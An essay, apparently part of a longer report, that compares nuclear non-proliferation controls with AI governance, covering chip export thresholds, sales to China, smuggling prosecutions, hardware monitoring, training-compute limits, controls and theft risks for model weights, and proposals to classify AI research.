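The department was more cautious in 2015, when the physicist Kenneth Ford sent it the manuscript of his history of the hydrogen bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2015), DOE's reviewers said the book contained Restricted Data, while Ford said all his technical information came from public sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015) reports that the reviewers asked for extensive changes but did not try to force Ford to make them or to stop publication. After *The New York Times* reported the dispute,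 Ford's book became the top-selling physics title on Amazon.

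## AI chips as the counterpart of fissile material

Officials can count AI chips, unlike the ideas in Morland's article. Developers train the largest AI models on many thousands of these specialised processors, housed in data centres that can use as much electricity as a town. People who want to model AI regulation on nuclear regulation therefore usually propose chips as the counterpart of uranium.

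*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known version of the analogy, in an appendix that compares two slow and expensive production chains. In the nuclear chain, mines and mills produce uranium concentrate, which enrichment plants turn into fuel or bomb material. In the AI chain, factories produce chips, which developers use to train a model that may be capable enough to be dangerous.

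"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" gives four reasons why compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect because they need so much power. A seller can refuse to supply a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of a file can pass it on. Processing power can be measured, and very few companies can make the chips. Sastry and colleagues note that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company.

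In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips and the buyer, and even trusted companies would have to report every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were there, and would verify that owners had really scrapped old chips. The controls are aimed mainly at terrorists and small hostile states. They argue that China might cooperate for the same reason that the United States wanted Russia to keep track of its fissile material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

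They also argue that compute largely determines what an AI model can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests. That is a good reason to watch compute, but the comparison with yield leaves out critical mass, the amount below which plutonium can't explode at all. AI has no known equivalent, because performance improves gradually with compute, and a developer with half as many chips can often train the same model in about twice the time. Lawmakers can therefore set a limit on chips, but they have no physical threshold on which to base it.

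### A chip is more like a centrifuge

Sastry and colleagues admit in a footnote that the analogy between AI chips and fissile material is inexact. Chips process data, so data corresponds to the nuclear material, an individual chip to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

Unlike the uranium in a bomb, the chips used to train a model don't become part of it. A country can't build a uranium bomb if inspectors remove its enriched uranium. But if they remove a developer's chips after training, the developer still has the model and can run it on other machines, usually far fewer than it took to train it.

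The same chips can also train one model after another, so a chip count measures only how fast models can be produced. To judge how soon Iran could make a bomb, inspectors needed to know both how much uranium it had and how many centrifuges could enrich it. A chip count is comparable only to the number of centrifuges. The closest counterpart to the uranium is data, which developers can copy freely.

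Nuclear law has had more trouble with equipment than with materials. Exporters have to judge whether a part is "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, American agencies mistook Iraq's aluminium tubes for centrifuge parts, and the IAEA had a much better estimate of Iran's uranium than of its centrifuges. If chips are like centrifuges, these cases are a better guide to chip controls than the record on plutonium.

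But chips are easier to control than centrifuges in two ways. Iraq and Iran could build enrichment equipment in their own workshops, but no country can make leading AI chips that way. Chips are also whole objects with serial numbers, so an inspector can count them like fuel assemblies at a reactor. The count should match the ledger exactly, without the measurement errors that hide kilograms of plutonium at a reprocessing plant.

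### How the export rule defines a chip

American export law already has a numerical definition of an advanced chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list of goods that may need an export licence, and AI chips come under entry 3A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the text of the entry, which depends on a figure called total processing performance (TPP):

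TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of times the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a total, in trillions per second. The industry counts each of these as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes results for different lengths comparable. Exporters add up the figures for all the processing units on the chip, and a TPP of 4,800 or more puts the chip in the strictest class.

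Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip design, sells one chip well above the line and designed another to stay below it:

| | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| MacTOPS with 16-bit numbers | 494.5 | 74 |
| TPP | 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824 | 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368 |
| Share of the 4,800 limit | 330% | 49% |

The entry also covers smaller chips with high performance for their area. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is in the strictest class if its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres is 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a company could avoid the limit by selling several small chips that together have the same processing power.

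TPP is a theoretical peak, so exporters normally calculate it from the design or the datasheet. A factory that makes chips for other companies may have neither, or may not be able to trust what the customer provides. In 2024 analysts found parts made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, in a Huawei AI processor, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. Another Chinese company had apparently placed the order.

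BIS therefore tells factories to presume that an advanced chip is in the strictest class. One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The factory can estimate this by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a 250 mm² chip would have 25 billion transistors and pass. Similarly, the NRC replaced "critical mass" with limits in grams.

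The definition still depends partly on purpose. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if its maker has neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Two chips with the same performance can therefore fall into different classes because of how their makers advertise them. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, which is over the limit, even though most buyers only want it for video games. A licence exception may apply to it. Many of the data centre chips that the definition covers also do harmless work, such as forecasting the weather or recommending products.

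### Chips designed to stay under the limit

The first version of the rule, in October 2022, combined the 4,800 limit with a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, at 4,992, exceeded both. Nvidia kept the A100's processing power, slowed its connections, and sold the result in China as the A800. A year later, BIS replaced the old criteria with simpler ones that left out connection speed, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

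Nvidia then developed the H20 for the Chinese market, as dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reports. The new rule also had a less strict class for data centre chips, which started at a TPP of 2,400 for most designs and 1,600 for denser ones. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and is not dense enough for the lower threshold to apply. TPP doesn't measure memory. The H20's memory is faster than that of the more powerful H100, which helps a great deal in running a trained model. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20 anyway, and Nvidia said it expected a charge of about $5.5 billion.

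Reactor developers also aim for just under a limit when they choose fuel enriched to 19.75%. But enrichment measures most of what makes uranium usable in a weapon, whereas a chip designer can reduce the one quantity in the definition and improve quantities the definition leaves out.

Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by combining more of them, whereas no amount of natural uranium will explode. Seven H20s have more combined TPP than one H200, although they use more power and lose some time exchanging data. In 2025 Huawei linked 384 of its own chips into a system that was faster, by its specifications, than Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent but used several times the electricity.

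Chips also improve quickly. The A100 came out in 2020 with a TPP just over the limit, and Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has about 36,000. A fixed limit of 4,800 therefore covers more of the market each year, including chips that are no longer close to the best. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such limits at least annually. BIS can revise them easily because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public first. Adding a nuclear material under section 51, by contrast, requires the President's signature and a thirty-day wait in Congress. The faster procedure suits a fast-changing technology, but it gives the affected companies less protection.

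### Selling the H200 to China

In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell the H200 and similar chips to China, and began to review each application individually. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, including AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. The definition of a controlled chip kept its TPP threshold of 4,800, but the practical limit for Chinese buyers rose to more than four times that.

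Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for these shipments. Sales to China must not reduce the supply to American customers or exceed half the number of chips shipped for use in the United States. Chinese buyers must screen their own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance and security, and the US government charges a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country for testing.

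The laboratory test is the closest equivalent in chip regulation to assaying uranium. It also created distrust, because the chips have to pass through the United States. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the Chinese government worried about hidden vulnerabilities in them, a concern that does not arise when plutonium is tested.

In February Nvidia had a licence to export only a small number of H200 chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, apparently of up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any. In the quarter to 25 October it sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had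 stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

Part of the explanation may be that China was restricting imports to encourage its own chipmakers. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already reached China.

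### Renting chips abroad

A company can use a chip without possessing it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips after the United States restricted sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented processing power to Chinese companies. A control on shipping chips doesn't obviously cover these rentals, because only the results go to China.

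BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. It reversed this position with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another listed country. That limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 15,824 TPP per H200, it works out to 758 H200s.

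The rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work between them, so two linked sites with 400 chips each are also over the limit. The NRC treats neighbouring nuclear sites as one for the same reason. But a Chinese company that rents 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators appears to stay under the limit at all of them. BIS can still require a licence in such a case by notifying a particular supplier.

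National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can become subject to the rule if the operator starts renting them to different customers. Testing the chip can't detect this change. Suppliers are supposed to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. Operators that already serve customers covered by the rule above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops use, so officials may also need to know what the customer is running.

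The new control includes a precise number, but much of it depends on terms that are harder to apply. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "remote access". BIS also now argues that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, because a rule from that year covered exports "for an entity" based in China. That is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice and its past support for a bill to give it this authority.

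The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and the four South-East Asian countries, with an exception for American-owned buyers that meet reporting requirements. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The controls are still based on the definition of a chip in entry 3A090.

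### Smuggling

Border officials can find plutonium with radiation detectors, but chips give off no radiation. A server with eight H100s looks much like any other server and sells for a few hundred thousand dollars.

American prosecutions give some idea of how smugglers work. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case in Texas involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. A Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said people in the scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and described the goods as ordinary computer parts. In a Florida case a month earlier, prosecutors alleged that the defendants had used a company that claimed to deal in property and sent 400 A100s to China through other countries.

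A larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to an American server maker. They alleged that a company in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers and passed many of them on to China, and that the defendants had set out thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors. If that is right, the auditors were counting servers without checking that they were real. An inspector who tests a drum of uranium would notice if it held sand instead, and chip inspectors need an equivalent test.

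Estimates of AI chip smuggling to China vary widely. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. They had to rely on public evidence, such as press reports about individual deals. The *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to trace at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months of 2025. Its figure is a minimum because it covers only the deals reporters could find.

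The highest estimate of the number of smuggled AI chips is more than ten times the lowest. The estimates differ this much because no authority keeps a complete record of who has the chips, not because chips are harder to count than plutonium.

### The objection that AI has no plutonium

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has "no equivalent excludable input", or no input that a group of governments can reliably withhold. The essay describes the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Chips come closest, according to the essay, but they are smuggled on a large scale despite tight controls. The essay also predicts that Chinese companies will catch up with the few firms that dominate chipmaking, and that better algorithms will reduce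 the number of chips developers need.

Uranium is present in ordinary rock and many countries mine it, so the essay draws too sharp a contrast when it says that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. Enriched uranium is scarce because enrichment is difficult, and advanced chips are scarce for a similar reason. Despite nuclear controls, Libya bought centrifuge equipment on the black market and North Korea built a bomb. If smuggling proved that an input wasn't excludable, enriched uranium wouldn't be excludable either.

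Defenders of chip controls can also reply that the controls have some effect even if some chips are smuggled. A smuggler has to pay intermediaries and risks prison, and may get no technical support for the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues claim only that their measures would reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver. That reduction may be enough to keep a terrorist group from assembling a large cluster, but it is less likely to stop China, which can afford the losses and is building its own chip industry.

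The essay's argument is stronger on how long chip controls can last. The amount of enriched uranium in a simple bomb has changed little since 1945, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Sastry and colleagues largely agree. They expect better hardware and software to weaken many compute controls, and they suggest that such controls may affect when a capability spreads more than whether it does. The essay accepts that export controls can delay that spread. The two therefore differ mainly on whether the delay justifies the controls, and on whether comparing chips to uranium makes governments expect too much of such controls. Both also recognise that publishing a model can undo much of what the controls achieve, since anyone can then copy it without training their own.

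### What inspectors can check today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 methods that governments might use to monitor chips or enforce rules on them, and rates how close each is to working. The table gives the ratings for some of the main methods.

| Method | What an official could learn or do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting a data centre | See which chips are there that day | Usable now |
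| Cloud companies' billing records | See how many chip-hours a customer used | Usable now |
| Monitoring electricity | Spot a large cluster | Usable now, but only roughly |
| Registry of chips | Find out who should have each chip | Near-term |
| Measuring signal delay | Check roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Meter on the chip | See how much calculation it has done | Needs research |
| Off-switch on the chip | Disable a chip whose licence has expired | Needs research |

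The methods that work today are mostly ones nuclear inspectors already use. Like the inspections in Iraq before 1991, they work best at places officials already know about. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, which is plausible for the largest ones, which draw hundreds of megawatts. But the 758 H200s in the remote access rule would need only about half a megawatt, or roughly one megawatt with the rest of the servers and the cooling. A cluster of that size would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

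Electricity use also can't show what a cluster is doing, since weather simulations need a lot of power too. Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring electricity use would mistake other work for AI training. Software that also monitors network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95% accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to disguise it.

Measuring signal delay could help detect smuggled chips. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time can't be more than 1,500 km away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key into another device. A dummy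 server couldn't answer at all. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such trusted servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

A registry would provide the missing record of who holds AI chips. Registration could start most easily at the factories, since fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023. This concentration of supply is the strongest similarity to the early nuclear industry, when nearly all the material came from the Atomic Energy Commission. But chips soon pass to a very large number of private owners, while only two American fuel companies hold licences for the most sensitive amounts of nuclear material. A registry that relied on every owner to report honestly would become less reliable with each transfer.

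Meters on the chips would give officials the most information, because they would measure use as well as possession. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari argues that a meter doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as inspectors can tell when somebody has broken it. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

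He cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. If work had started when he published in April 2026, the meters would be common between late 2031 and 2034. The plan also depends on a few companies still making nearly all advanced chips by then, because a new manufacturer outside the agreement could sell chips without meters.

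## Training runs and model weights as controlled items

An enrichment plant produces uranium that a laboratory can test without knowing who made it. A cluster of AI chips produces a file of model weights, and a law could control either that file or the training run that produced it. American officials combined the two in a January 2025 export rule, which covered model weights based on the size of the training run.

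### Counting operations

Before training, a model's weights (also called parameters) are more or less random and its output is meaningless. During training, a computer feeds it text in short pieces called tokens and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. For a standard language model, the number of calculations is easy to estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and then about four more to work out how to adjust it.

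The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The export rule's threshold was 10²⁶ operations, so Llama 3.1 reached 38% of it. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach it with a model of that size. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count when estimating training operations. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so an estimate based on all of them would be about eighteen times too high.

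A developer knows these numbers and can keep an exact log. An outsider usually has to estimate the total from the chips. An H200 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second at its peak, and developers typically achieve 30% to 50% of that in training. Suppose an inspector knows that a company ran 30,000 of them for 97 days. The run comes to about 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations at 30% and about 1.2 × 10²⁶ at 50%, so the inspector can't tell whether it exceeded the threshold. By comparison, the expected error at a plant making plutonium fuel is 0.5%.

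Ansari finds that the American, European and British approaches all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent way to check them. He describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. H200s running at 40% of peak performance would take about 70 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. But a customer who split the work equally among four cloud companies would use a quarter of those chip-hours at each, so a warning set at half the threshold would never go off.

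### What belongs to a run

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) counts the operations used in any later training as well as the first run, but not those used to collect and prepare the data. A model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations is below the threshold, and another 6 × 10²⁴ would take it over, even if the extra training only made its replies more polite.

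The exclusion for data is harder to apply. Developers often have a large model write worked solutions and then train a smaller model on them. The operations used to write the solutions arguably count as preparing data, although much of the smaller model's ability comes from those solutions. In another common method, a model attempts thousands of problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Lawyers could argue over whether the attempts count as training or data collection.

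An inspector with the finished weight file can count its parameters but can't determine from it how many tokens were used in training. A training-compute threshold therefore classifies weights by how they were produced, as the original definition of byproduct material did for isotopes. Enrichment, by contrast, is a property of the uranium itself, which a mass spectrometer can measure without any records.

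### Why the count drifts away from the danger

BIS, the export control agency, chose the number of operations used in training as "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It relied on evidence that performance improves with computing power when the model's design is fixed. But designs change, and BIS acknowledged in the same rule that developers of closed models, whose weights are not public, had found ways to get better performance from the same amount of computing.

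Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. The research group Epoch AI usually estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year, a figure still in wide use in 2025. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4. In December Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, tentatively suggested that the factor might be as high as 60 for developers catching up with abilities that others had already shown. The table gives the number of operations needed to match a model that took 10²⁶ at the start, and includes a yearly factor of 10 as an intermediate example.

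| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch's figure is based on how well models predict text, and Scher's on scores from tests of ability, which also improve when developers train on better data or on the output of stronger models. In November 2025, researchers at MIT found that much of the past gain appears only in large models. If they are right, a regulator can't correct for drift by dividing the threshold by the same number each year. But even at the lowest of these rates, a model just over the threshold in January 2025 would have been matched a year later by one well under it.

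Developers have also moved some of the computing out of training. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, many models write out long reasoning before they answer. Each token a model writes takes about two operations per parameter. A model the size of Llama 3.1 uses about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 500-token answer, and about a hundred times as many if it first reasons for 50,000 tokens. The answer is often much better, but the training count leaves out this computing. It does include the further training that teaches the model to reason well. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computing to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, so a regulator who ranked the two by training operations would have ranked the weaker model higher.

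Small specialised models are a separate problem because some can be dangerous despite needing little compute to train. Sastry and colleagues, who favour regulating compute, list such models among the limits of that approach.

Plutonium-239 made in 1945 has lost about 0.2% of its atoms to radioactive decay, and the rest split as readily as they did then. Enrichment has become much cheaper since, which makes enriched uranium easier to obtain but doesn't change what uranium of a given enrichment can do. Even the dispute over the 20% enrichment threshold is about what a bomb-maker can do with material whose properties are fixed.

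People who want to update an operations threshold disagree about whether to lower or raise it. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. But the computing used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. He cites a recommendation to raise the European Union's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. Lowering a threshold would keep it tied to a fixed level of ability, while raising it would limit the rule to the leading developers, and no single number can do both for long.

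### The weights category of January 2025

*Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes the rule's controls on model weights as the first of their kind. A new entry in the export list, 4E091, covered the parameters, meaning any values learned during training, of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The entry also covered models trained abroad if the developer had used advanced chips subject to American export rules.

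BIS set no minimum number of copies because, it reasoned, a terrorist group with one copy could permanently use all of the model's capabilities. Duties for nuclear material increase with the amount, but a second copy of the weights adds little to the danger of the first.

The entry left out published weights, partly because BIS knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best published models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Small companies had built some of the leading translation tools on published models, and independent researchers used such models to study safety. A licence requirement for publishing would also have raised First Amendment questions.

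This exemption, which has no equivalent for plutonium, meant that a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but could have published them for the whole world without one. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out that developers can't withdraw access to weights once they have published them. BIS said it would keep monitoring the risks, but it could have controlled only models that nobody had published yet.

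### A threshold that moves with published models

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, even if their training had exceeded 10²⁶ operations. People have little reason to steal a closed model when a better one is available for free.

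The exemption depends on a second threshold, which is the number of operations needed to train a model that matches the best published model on a combination of widely used tests. If that number is 3 × 10²⁶, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is exempt, but one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ needs a licence. The number rises if a better published model appears and falls if developers find more efficient training methods. Exporters could classify their own models using published guidance, or ask BIS to do it. The government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to give technical opinions.

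The second threshold ties the rule more closely to danger, but nobody can calculate it from a training log. It requires choosing the tests, deciding how to combine them and estimating how much computing a typical developer would need. Officials used both thresholds because the first was easy to check and the second kept its meaning.

It also means that a closed model leaves the category once a published model catches up with it. Epoch estimated in November 2024, shortly before BIS issued the rule, that the best published models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. With a lag that short, many closed models would need protection under the rule for only a few months. But these estimates rest mostly on general tests, and a published model can match a closed one on mathematics and still be far behind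 at other tasks, such as breaking into computer networks.

### What exporters would have had to do

The rule applied to moving the file itself and put no new limits on using a model over the internet, so most users would have noticed no change. A company based in the United States or one of 18 listed allies could have stored covered weights in most countries without a licence, if it met specified security conditions by January 2026. It could not have sent them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. Anyone else would have needed a licence, and BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of refusal unless the weights were going to one of the listed countries.

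If a cloud company trained a covered model for the American subsidiary of a company based outside the listed countries, it was also supposed to ask whether the customer meant to send the weights abroad. A cloud company that didn't ask risked aiding a violation.

Companies never had to comply, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by GAO, Congress's auditors, although people often describe it as withdrawn from the date of the announcement. GAO also concludes that the announcement was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. BIS sent the White House a final rule in February 2026 and took it back in March, according to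 Chemical Facility Security News' blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An official agenda had described that rule as rescinding parts of the framework. Because BIS never enforced the category, it is evidence of how officials would define weights, but not of whether the definition would have worked.

### Why the books always balance

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes. A copy that works as well as the original fits on a portable drive, and a fast office connection of 10 gigabits a second could send it in about eleven minutes.

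Material accounting is no help here. Suppose a company starts the year with five copies of its weights, makes two more and deletes one. It should have six, and it finds six:

5 + 2 − 1 − 6 = 0

If a thief copied the weights file in July, the company would still count six copies, and the difference from its records would still be zero. At a plutonium plant, measurement errors can hide a theft, and better instruments make hiding it harder. Even a perfect count of files would not reveal the copying, because the originals are all still there.

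A company can compute a short digital fingerprint of a model's weight file and use it to identify exact copies. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a thief can defeat the check by training the model a little further. The company might still recognise its model by comparing the weights statistically, though only if it can obtain the stolen file.

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a download link on a public forum. Meta could ask websites to take copies down, but it could not recover every copy. BIS wrote that after even one diversion of a covered model, further spread would be difficult to prevent.

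### Guarding a few copies

Defenders of weight controls can reply that Meta's mistake was sharing its weights with so many recipients. BIS judged that developers closely guarded their most advanced closed weights, and a company can protect a file on a small number of servers without relying on inventory records to detect a theft. In 2024 RAND, a research organisation, recommended keeping all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems.

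The size of a model's weight file can make it harder to steal. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. If a company limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 81 days to remove an 810-gigabyte file through that connection, and staff might notice. Storing each parameter in half a byte, which usually makes the model only slightly worse, would cut that to about 20 days. Inspectors at large reprocessing plants also watch the exits because they can't rely on the annual totals.

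This reply is strongest for a model that its developer hasn't released. To serve millions of customers, a company has to put working copies on many machines. Eight H200s have enough memory for one copy of Llama 3.1, so a data centre with 80,000 H200s could hold up to 10,000 copies. BIS recognised that American developers may need to store models abroad to give foreign customers good service. One company may still control all those copies, but protecting them involves more employees, contractors and buildings.

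A thief could run a stolen model of that size on a single server, so restrictions on large clusters of chips would do little to stop them from using it.

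## Secrecy rules for AI research and for what AI models say

Limits on chips and training runs weaken whenever somebody finds a way to get the same performance from less computing. Some people who want to slow AI development therefore propose restricting the research itself, with the Atomic Energy Act as their model. A separate argument is that a chatbot's explanation of how to build a nuclear weapon may already be Restricted Data under the Act.

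### Andreessen's account

The idea of classifying AI research reached a wide audience in December 2024, when the investor Marc Andreessen went on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast and described his meetings with Biden administration officials. By his account, when he objected that the government couldn't restrict mathematics that people already knew, officials answered that it had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics underneath AI. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he found the meetings, held in May 2024, "absolutely horrifying" and that they were a key reason he endorsed Donald Trump.

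Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed this description, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*. Altman didn't speak for the government, so his denial can't settle what officials told Andreessen. But Andreessen's account is one participant's recollection, and he invests in the kind of company that such a policy would hurt.

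The story exaggerates the history. The Atomic Energy Commission freed mathematics and most basic research from secrecy in 1948, and officials could identify the physics that stayed secret by its connection to bombs, uranium or plutonium.

### The Atomic Energy Act as a precedent

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) examines whether American law would allow the government to classify AI research. Aaron Scher supervised the project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI calls the analysis a starting point because the subject is outside the team's expertise.

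Mark considers the Act a ready precedent because it already covers research outside government, including at universities, and provides for penalties, injunctions and declassification. Congress could copy these parts. Mark also suggests that nuclear secrecy may have worked indirectly, since there have been no widely publicised reports of terrorists or other private groups possessing nuclear weapons.

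The lack of such reports is weak evidence that secrecy works, because controls on plutonium and enriched uranium explain it at least as well. Mark concedes that a bomb-maker needs materials the public can't get, and that AI may not require anything similar. Mark sees this as a reason for a strong classification scheme. But it also makes the nuclear record a poor guide to how such a scheme would perform, because nuclear secrecy never had to work without the material controls.

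No agency had the authority to classify AI research when Mark was writing. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major political or economic importance. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so an agency could hardly argue that classifying AI research was a minor question. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. President Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make AI developers report on their models. Mark thinks the Act would be a poor basis for secrecy because Congress wrote it to increase the supply of goods.

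Mark also wants Congress to exempt the new agency from much of the usual procedure. An important rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and another 90 days in review. That is as much as eight months, not counting drafting, and AI methods can change a good deal in that time. But public comments are how an agency would find out if its definition covered material taught in university statistics courses, so skipping them is a particularly bad idea for a rule that depends heavily on its wording.

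### Code, weights and the freedom to publish

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Export rules treated such programs as munitions, so he needed a licence. A federal court held that his source code, the version programmers read and write, was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed.

Mark reasons from this case that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them, teach them and discuss them with each other. Mark thinks model weights are probably unprotected, because they instruct a machine and people don't debate their billions of numbers one at a time. In this respect, Mark compares weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs.

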